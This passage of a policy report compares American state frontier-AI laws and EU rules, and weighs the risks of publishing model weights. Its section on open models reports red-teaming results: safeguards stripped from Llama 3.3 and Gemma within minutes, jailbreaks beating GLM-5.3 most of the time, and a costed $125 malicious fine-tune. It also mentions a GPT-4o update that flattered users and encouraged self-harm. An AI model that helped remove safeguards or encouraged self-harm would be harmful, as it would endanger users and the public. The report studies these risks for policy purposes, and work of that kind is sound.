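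Test results from Europe would also apply to the model Larch sells elsewhere. If testers found that the model could help someone make a pathogen, Larch would know this about the version it sells in Texas too, and would find it hard to defend a fix that protected only Europeans. But the European rule wouldn't stop Larch from releasing the model in Texas before the testers finished.

A label is the easiest of the three to keep local. Manufacturers found it cheaper to put the Proposition 65 warning on every box, but software can check a user's location and add a label only when the law requires one. Americans would probably see European labels only if their own legislatures copied the rule.

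An order to stop training a dangerous model would work more like a merger veto, because the developer would have no finished model to sell anywhere. Anthropic's proposal to let a court halt work on a model would give California this kind of power over developers within its courts' jurisdiction.

### A forecast for California

Josephson applied Bradford's conditions to California in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Josephson based the resulting probabilities on personal judgement rather than a statistical model, but gives the reasoning for each.

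The first rule would require safety features in any model trained on Californians' personal data. Josephson put the chance of a *de facto* California effect at about 80%. Developers train on text from the internet, which rarely records where each author lives, so a developer in London could not remove Californians' data. Data also enters early in development, which makes a second version expensive. California voters had also shown support for strict privacy rules in 2020, when 56% backed a tougher law that created an agency to enforce it.

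Josephson's estimate was only about 20% for a rule triggered by the computing power used in training. An hour's search had found no serious public discussion of such a rule. A developer could also save a snapshot of its model before training crossed the threshold and sell that version to Californians. It would be less capable but cost almost nothing extra to make. The estimate was again about 80% for rules based on how risky a use was, like those in the EU's draft AI Act, partly because California and the EU would reinforce each other.

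In SB 53, California chose the kind of trigger that Josephson thought least likely to spread, and New York and Illinois copied it. Josephson was therefore wrong about the lack of political support, at least after ChatGPT. The snapshot trick matters less than it seemed to in 2022, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, follow and publish documents. Selling Californians a weaker model to avoid those requirements would be expensive and bring developers little benefit.

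The law firm DLA Piper's guide to the Illinois act, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), points out that state transparency rules can have national effects because anyone can read what companies disclose. A safety framework that Larch publishes for California is equally useful to a hospital in Ohio.

It is harder to show that SB 53 changed what developers do outside California. Leading companies had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and CSIS found that the state bills that became law mirrored industry practice. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard for all their customers, as many companies did with the GDPR. But Facebook transferred 1.5 billion users' contracts out of the GDPR's reach, which is a reason to wait for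 evidence before accepting that prediction.

CSIS attributes the similarity between American and European rules mainly to the same companies, academics and campaigners working on both, so the similarity does not show that Brussels exported its own rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The American threshold comes from an order President Biden issued in 2023, before the EU finished its act.

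California hasn't tried Josephson's rule on personal data, but Meta's experience in Europe suggests a weakness in the forecast. In June 2024, after pressure from the Irish regulator, Meta paused a plan to train its models on public posts by European users. It could do this because it knew roughly where its users lived. Josephson's argument works for text copied from the open web, but less well for a company training on its own customers' data.

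### What the states took from one another

The *de jure* effect is much clearer, since New York and Illinois copied California's main definitions and duties. Some differences remain.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
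| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

(The deadlines are as CSIS gives them. All three laws shorten them to 24 hours when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.)

New York's bill was weakened before it became law. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. An earlier draft had also protected whistleblowers. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes how Governor Hochul's amendments moved the act closer to California's. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

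Copying California also made New York's law stricter in places. California had lowered the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and added the risk that developers lose control of a model. New York adopted both changes.

Illinois generally took the stronger provision where California's and New York's laws differed, according to DLA Piper. It combined California's whistleblower protection with New York's higher fines for repeat violations, and added the audits that both states had dropped. But it seems to have chosen California's slower deadline for incident reports.

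An auditor will check only whether Larch follows its own safety framework and whether its internal controls work, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Larch may also remove trade secrets and security details before it sends the report to the state, and no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the gain in accountability real but modest and urges other states to define what an adequate framework must contain.

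*Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report by John Bailey of the free-market American Enterprise Institute, defends the less prescriptive approach. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute, since the test could be useless within a year. It is less persuasive against requiring an outside reviewer to judge whether a company's framework is adequate, because the reviewer could update the tests.

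Illinois improved on the two earlier laws without any developer having to leave a state. Its legislators could compare two finished texts and keep what they liked, but they had little evidence of how either worked. California's act had been in force for six months when Illinois signed its own, and New York's had not yet taken effect. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe producing evidence for later policy as one of the law's main purposes. They think California still has to build up independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. Illinois's audits might help with independent evaluation, but the first reports are at least a year away.

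States can copy mistakes just as quickly. In 2025 California required large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom warned that the law threatened users' privacy and asked the legislature to fix it before it took effect. By then, the R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* reports, the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. R Street, a free-market think tank, opposes most such mandates and chose an example that suits its case. Still, Newsom had signed the law himself, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

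Outside frontier safety, many states have retreated from ambitious AI laws. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that governors vetoed or derailed several broad bills as too onerous, including ones on biased AI systems, and that legislators responded with narrower ones. The GW centre says President Trump's December 2025 order weakened laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. If that is right, federal pressure weakened those laws more than competition from other states did.

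OpenAI likes the shared template and, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, calls it "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws add up to a national standard. One set of duties is cheaper to follow than three, and these duties are fairly light. Only each state's attorney general can enforce them, so people harmed by a model can't sue under them. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the start-up lobbying group Engine, raises the concern that rules designed for the richest developers will also affect the small companies that build on those developers' models.

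In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would turn the states' approach into federal law, require independent audits and override other state laws.

### What Europeans have had to wait for

Several companies have kept AI products out of the EU, usually for months rather than permanently. The cases below result from two laws, the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which makes the largest technology platforms open their systems to competitors.

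| Product | Law at issue | How long the EU waited |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | GDPR | Almost four months, March to July 2023 |
| Meta's AI assistant | GDPR | Nine months after Meta postponed it, June 2024 to March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4 | GDPR | No end date in the licences |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | DMA | Five months, October 2024 to March 2025 |
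| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | DMA | Three months, September to December 2025 |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | DMA | No date given when Apple announced the delay in June 2026 |

Meta's restriction on its Llama models is the closest of these cases to a permanent withdrawal. In July 2024 the company blamed the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation and told the news site Axios that its difficulty was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Its licences for the Llama models that can process images bar EU residents and companies based in the EU from using the models directly, but let them use products that others build with the models. A bank in Lyon could therefore buy an American company's service based on Llama 4, but it couldn't build the same service itself. The exclusion put European developers at a disadvantage and did little to keep the models' output away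 from Europeans.

Apple's latest delay in the EU affects Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, the company complained that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for offering Siri AI while "safely supporting other virtual assistants". ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that EU officials held Apple responsible. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) notes that the company gave no timetable this time.

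Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on its Mac computers and its headset. The EU applies the DMA's strictest duties to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to those of the Mac and the headset, so the pattern supports Apple's claim that the DMA was the reason for the delay. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) describes critics who see the delay as a deliberate way to put pressure on the EU. The pattern also fits their view, because Apple would withhold the feature from the same devices in either case.

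The earlier delays give some reason to doubt that Apple needed the law to change. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones after a five-month delay, with the DMA still in force. Siri AI was also delayed in China, according to *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (Chen, 2026), so the EU isn't the only large market where Apple has chosen to launch late.

The products in the table show that companies will delay or withhold a product even from a market as large as the EU. But none was kept out because of the AI Act's safety duties, so they are weak evidence that safety testing would drive frontier models away. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025 but stayed in the European market.

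### When products disappear

Small companies may respond differently. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, covers 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It reports that about a third of the available apps left the store after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

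The four economists then used a model of the app market to estimate its long-run size with and without the GDPR. They estimated that the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit people got from apps by about a third. New apps matter a lot in this calculation because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. The estimate leaves out any gains in privacy, and some of the apps that left may have handled data badly. The GDPR applied to every developer with European users at the same time, so the study had no unaffected group of comparable apps. Other changes at the Play Store in 2018 could account for part of the fall.

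A hobbyist whose torch app earns $50 a month will abandon it over a few hours of legal work, but Larch would not leave Europe over that. The American state laws also exempt small developers from their heaviest duties, which should prevent most exits of this kind.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority announced an order against ChatGPT, objecting to how OpenAI had collected personal data for training and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI promptly blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April. By then it had added an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. On 25 April it had also given users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of training, though it did not credit Italy for that change.

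David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's block on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% relative to the other countries over the first two working days after the block, then recovered.

Workarounds probably explain part of the recovery. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries that had matched its behaviour before the block. After the block, Italians searched more for tools that hide a user's location and made more use of Tor, a network that also hides it. They could also still use Microsoft's Bing, which ran on an OpenAI model.

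Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study casts doubt on the 50% figure. Using daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, they found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ChatGPT block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The workarounds may matter more to a regulator than the lost output. Withdrawal protects a country's residents only if they can't still easily reach the product. Italians who bypassed the block were using a version of ChatGPT that did not yet include the changes their regulator wanted.

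### Paying for harm from imported software

From 9 December 2026, the EU's new Product Liability Directive will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. This rule is sales-based and doesn't tell developers how to build their models. Someone harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses.

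It also covers foreign manufacturers. If Larch sells from Texas, a victim in Lyon can sue Larch itself, the company that imported the software into the EU, or a representative whom Larch has appointed there. Software that a user downloads straight from a Texan server may have no importer. But the AI Act makes most foreign providers of general-purpose models appoint a representative in the EU, and that representative might be liable too, though the courts have yet to decide.

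Liability reduces the externality that made leaving attractive. Under the directive, Larch would owe more to its European victims wherever it was headquartered. It could choose its own precautions, and would probably apply them worldwide if a separate European version was expensive.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued in September 2026 that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies, and that developers should stop asking to replace them with an approval process. His argument is plausible for a medical chatbot that recommends the wrong dose, because the victim, the product and the harm are easy to identify. It is much less plausible for a cyberattack, because the victim may never learn which model the attacker used, and a court may blame the attacker alone. A pandemic could cause more damage than any developer could pay for. Even a victim with a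 strong case might have trouble collecting, since Larch could keep few assets in Europe, and the victim would then have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment.

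## What escapes control when model weights are published

OpenAI could block ChatGPT in Italy in 2023, and later restore it with an age check, because it controlled access to the model. Once Larch publishes a model's weights, it can't control access for anyone who has downloaded them.

### Hosted and published models compared

| What Larch can do | If it hosts the model | If it has published the weights |
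|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | See requests and look for signs of misuse | See nothing that happens on other people's machines |
| Filter requests and answers | Block dangerous ones | Supply a filter that users can switch off |
| Patch a fault | Fix it once for everyone | Offer a new version that users may ignore |
| Suspend a user | Close the account | Nothing, because there is no account |
| Withdraw the model | Switch it off | Remove its own download page |

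After publishing a model's weights, Larch can still host the model with every control in place. But a customer it bans can download the weights or rent the same model from a company that runs it without filters.

Losing the ability to withdraw a model matters most when a fault turns up after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with that of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published later that year. People download it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI can't recall any of those copies.

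Nobody can undo publication, because each copy of the weights works as well as the original and anyone who has one can make more. Removing the download page still slows the spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Larch could also draw users away by releasing a safer replacement. Neither step would stop someone who wants the old model precisely because it is less safe.

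Larch can forbid misuse in its licence, but to enforce it, Larch would have to find the people who break it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

The cost of hardware is also a weak barrier. The largest open models need a server full of expensive chips, but anyone can rent one. Smaller models also improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

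### How well safeguards survive

In May 2026 the *Financial Times*, working with the AI safety group Alice, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused. In the same tests, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details. The Irish Times published the newspaper's report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

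The tests showed that the models would answer, but not that the answers were accurate or hard to find elsewhere. Nobody involved disputed that the safeguards can be removed. Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models and pointed to its pre-release testing.

The tool's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He had stripped the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download many files, and some users want franker fiction rather than help with weapons. Still, Casper and colleagues describe thousands of models altered to disable safeguards, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* People can also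 weaken safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose.

Government institutes have mostly tested open models as published. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on browser software with no stated criminal purpose. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats these results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be, because people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals.

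Other tests had similar results. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but UK AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

Japan's AI Safety Institute found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

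*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so CAISI's findings on the earlier model are more neutral evidence.

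Firefox's makers publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users, and that code contains clues to the weakness. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A company that hosted the model could look for customers doing this and close their accounts, but it couldn't stop people who run the published weights on their own hardware.

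### How far behind the open models are

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Researchers usually measure how far open models trail closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December with an index that combines many tests. The leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323, which Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

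Fable 5 is one of the two models that the Commerce Department closed to foreigners in June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Less than five months after Fable 5 came out, therefore, people anywhere in the world could download a model with a higher general score. (It may not have been as good at hacking, the ability that had worried Washington.)

Other researchers have used different measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an index of hacking ability on which GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 (157), a closed model from March, and GPT-5.5 (162), from April. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking exercises and simulated attacks.

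| Measured by | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
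| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The shorter estimates may understate how far open models lag, because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. CAISI also put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

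The lag also depends on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and it has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone publishes a better model. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the time between first building an ability and first publishing weights that have it may be longer than any of these figures.

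Estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones show no clear trend. UK AISI's estimate for hacking had fallen from a range of six to ten months in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate for general ability had risen from three months to four. UK AISI warned that its July result might not hold for the big jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April, and the October figure suggests that open models needed longer to match that jump.

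A model that is only a few months behind can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real attack could be harder, but a real attacker can keep trying and may need to succeed only once.

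### What a few months buy

Suppose a law requires companies to put strong safeguards on hosted models but exempts open-weight ones. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by m months, the law keeps any given ability behind safeguards for about m months. After that, anyone can download an open-weight model with the same ability and remove its safeguards. The White House's voluntary review scheme has a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that the scheme reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models yet.

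Models keep gaining new abilities, and the law would protect the public from each one only for its first few months. At any given time, safeguards would cover the most capable models but not those with the abilities of six months earlier.

How much this is worth depends on what defenders do with the time. Suppose that a new hacking ability would do $200 million of damage in its first month without safeguards. Defenders use the hosted model to repair their software, so the monthly damage that attackers could do falls by a tenth each month. If the ability is open to everyone from the start, the damage adds up to $2 billion in the long run. If an open model brings it m months later, the share of that damage avoided is

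1 − 0.9^m,

which comes to 27% for a lag of three months and 47% for six. (The figures are invented.) If defenders repaired nothing, the same damage would simply start later.

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026, when it gave an early version of Mythos only to selected defenders. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But those vulnerabilities still had to be repaired, and in the Firefox test even the repairs helped the attacker until users installed them.

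The calculation assumes that safeguards on hosted models work in the meantime, though skilled groups have sometimes got past them. It also assumes a fixed lag, but if the law slowed closed developers and left open ones alone, the lag would shrink, which is a form of displacement. Most importantly, it assumes that somebody keeps publishing strong models. If everyone stopped, the same law could protect people for much longer.

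### Who keeps publishing

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. OpenRouter's traffic is only a small part of the market and may not be typical. In Europe, Mistral published the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

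Ergo gives a rough idea of what would happen if the Chinese companies stopped publishing. On Raschka's measure, the lag would double from three months to six. The longer lag would still be useful for a hacking ability like the one above, but it wouldn't keep the ability behind safeguards for good, because one willing publisher is enough to end the protection, just as one lax country could cause all the harm in the two-government game. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Such a ban couldn't have stopped Moonshot from publishing in China.

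Publishers may become more cautious on their own. Z.ai went public in January 2026, and its new shareholders might one day question why it gives its best product away. A company could also decide that a model is too dangerous to publish. A person close to Meta told the *Financial Times* that the company would not publish any model with "catastrophic" risks that it couldn't sufficiently reduce.

Open developers may also be catching up through distillation, by training their models on the answers of closed ones. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of it to build competing models.

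People disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), reported an American official's view that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by finding and closing the accounts that collect their models' answers. A law that delayed the release of closed models would also delay the copying. If distillation is a minor factor, neither step would gain much time.

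Mythos offers a rough test of whether restricting access to a model keeps open models from matching it. Few outsiders could use the early version, so competitors had little chance to train on its answers, and in October no open model had matched it on the hacking index. But the open model GLM-5.3 also scored below GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, so the result may only show that both models were hard to match.

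### Making published models safer

Safeguards that Larch builds in before release are the most likely to survive. For example, it could train the model without texts about making pathogens. Someone who later removed the model's refusals would then get little information about the subject from it. UK AISI, working with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering the training data in this way was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, with no significant loss of performance.

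Other attempts have worked less well. Casper and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data had no useful effect on gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for behaviors such as toxic language. One filtering method took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Hacking may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A determined user with enough data could also teach a model what its developer left out.

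Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the *Financial Times* that a model without dangerous knowledge might fail to detect when someone was misusing it. That weakness would matter more in a hosted model than in one with published weights, whose refusals are easier to remove.

Developers have also tried to train models to resist later tampering. UK AISI reported in 2025 that people could undo the existing methods in minutes, with only dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues think such methods can at best make tampering laborious. That might still deter a casual user, but one skilled person is enough to do the work and post the altered model.

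Larch could instead release the model to a few users first and to everyone later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. According to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, in August 2026 the company gave the model to trusted partners and held back the weights while it completed safety work. It also launched a service that uses the model to search code for weaknesses, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes. By late September Z.ai had released the model publicly, so defenders had gained a few weeks at most. Anthropic's researchers found the model's safeguards easy to bypass.

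The waiting time is more useful if the developer tests what the model could do for people who want to misuse it. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it by retraining it to carry out malicious tasks. The company went ahead after concluding that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan and colleagues object that under this standard each new release makes the next one easier to justify. Within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

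Özcan and colleagues would set stricter conditions for more capable models, and might release the weights of the most dangerous ones only to verified users. That would preserve some benefits of openness, but a verified user could still leak the weights.

### The case for publishing

Someone who downloads a model can rely on it in a way that a customer of a hosted service cannot. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026, its customers lost it for more than two weeks. A hospital running a downloaded model would have noticed nothing. Its patients' records would also never leave the building. The missing controls that worry regulators are the reason for both advantages. (Whether altered copies act as a check on powerful developers is a matter for the next section.)

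Open models are also cheap. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for the closed Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2. The low price helps attackers too, but most people who want cheaper AI have ordinary uses for it.

When a model's weights are published, researchers can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier. Some of UK AISI's work also requires access to weights. If companies published no weights, outsiders would have to take more of their safety claims on trust.

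Some groups would have no suitable AI without open models. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, for which there is almost no commercial market. East African farmers diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on the economic value of open AI models.

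A phone app for cassava can't help anyone attack a power station, so rules confined to the most capable models would not cover it. In July 2025, some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others. Larger models have benefits too. Safety researchers and people defending computer systems have good reason to study the strongest models they can get.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face had engineers who could deploy an open model during an attack. A small hospital would probably have to wait for someone to sell it a finished product, while attackers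 could start using the model as soon as they had downloaded it.

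## Who answers for a modified copy, and what forks keep in check

Anyone who downloads a model can alter it and share the altered version. If that version harms someone, the original publisher may never have known that the version existed, and a regulator has to work out who had a duty to prevent the harm.

### From publisher to user

Suppose Larch publishes the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Osier, an imaginary company in Ghent, retrains the model and posts its own version on a hosting site. A French bank downloads Osier's version and uses it to answer customers' questions.

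| | EU AI Act | California's and New York's acts |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | All of a provider's duties, including those for systemic risk | Safety framework, report at release, incident reports |
| Osier | None as a model provider, unless its change took over a third of the original's computing power | None, unless its own training passes 10²⁶ operations |
| The hosting site | None as a model provider | None |
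| The bank | Depends on how it uses the model | None |
| The bank's customer | None | None |

(New York's act applies from 1 January 2027.)

Under the EU's act, Larch is the provider even though it gives the model away. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer rather than the repository.

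The act exempts open-source developers from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Larch gets no exemption because its model is at 20 times the threshold above which the act presumes systemic risk.

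A smaller publisher keeps the exemption only if its licence lets anyone use, alter and share the model without paying. It loses the exemption if the licence bans commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licences, requires companies with very large numbers of users to ask for a separate licence.

Larch could try to avoid the act by clearly forbidding any use of its model in the EU, including inside other companies' products. A company that ignored this and sold a product containing the model there would then become the model's provider, even though it might know little about how Larch trained it. Meta's licence for Llama 4 probably doesn't have this effect, because it lets Europeans use products that others build with the model.

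Osier becomes a provider if its change significantly alters what the model can do or the risks it poses. The Commission's rough test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. If Osier can't find out or estimate the original's computing power, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only the change if the model is an ordinary one, but takes on the full set of duties if it is a systemic-risk model like Larch's. The Commission expected few modifiers to exceed the threshold at first. Its guidelines do not bind the courts.

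Neither California's act nor New York's covers Osier, because it used so little computing power itself. New York's act also doesn't regulate companies that deploy models, or ordinary users, as a separate class, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by treating a fine-tuned copy as a regulated model in its own right once the fine-tuning reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

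According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a bank that builds its own chatbot around a model must tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If the bank used the model for loan decisions, it would also take on the heavier duties of a high-risk provider. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a company that puts its own name on a model should also count as its provider. They accept that a company could avoid this by using a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT".

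### A $125 change

Larch's model has 1 trillion parameters. Suppose someone retrains it on 10 million tokens of hate speech or working attack code. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes

6 × 10¹² × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

That is about 42 hours for one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its top speed, or roughly $125 if a chip costs $3 an hour to rent. In practice, many chips would share the job because the model is too big for one. The EU's test would require 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, about a million times as many as the alteration. Nobody has to assess the risks of the altered model, although Larch assessed those of the model it published.

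Hacker and Holweg argue that the act must cover some modifiers, using the example of a model retrained on hate speech. A test based only on computing power does not cover that example. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so the gap extends to ordinary fine-tuning.

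The Commission chose a fraction of the original model's computing power because the same change takes more computing on a larger model. The test is also easy to apply. But it measures how much computing a change takes rather than what the change does, so a company that retrained a model extensively to make it safer could become a provider while the person who spent $125 did not.

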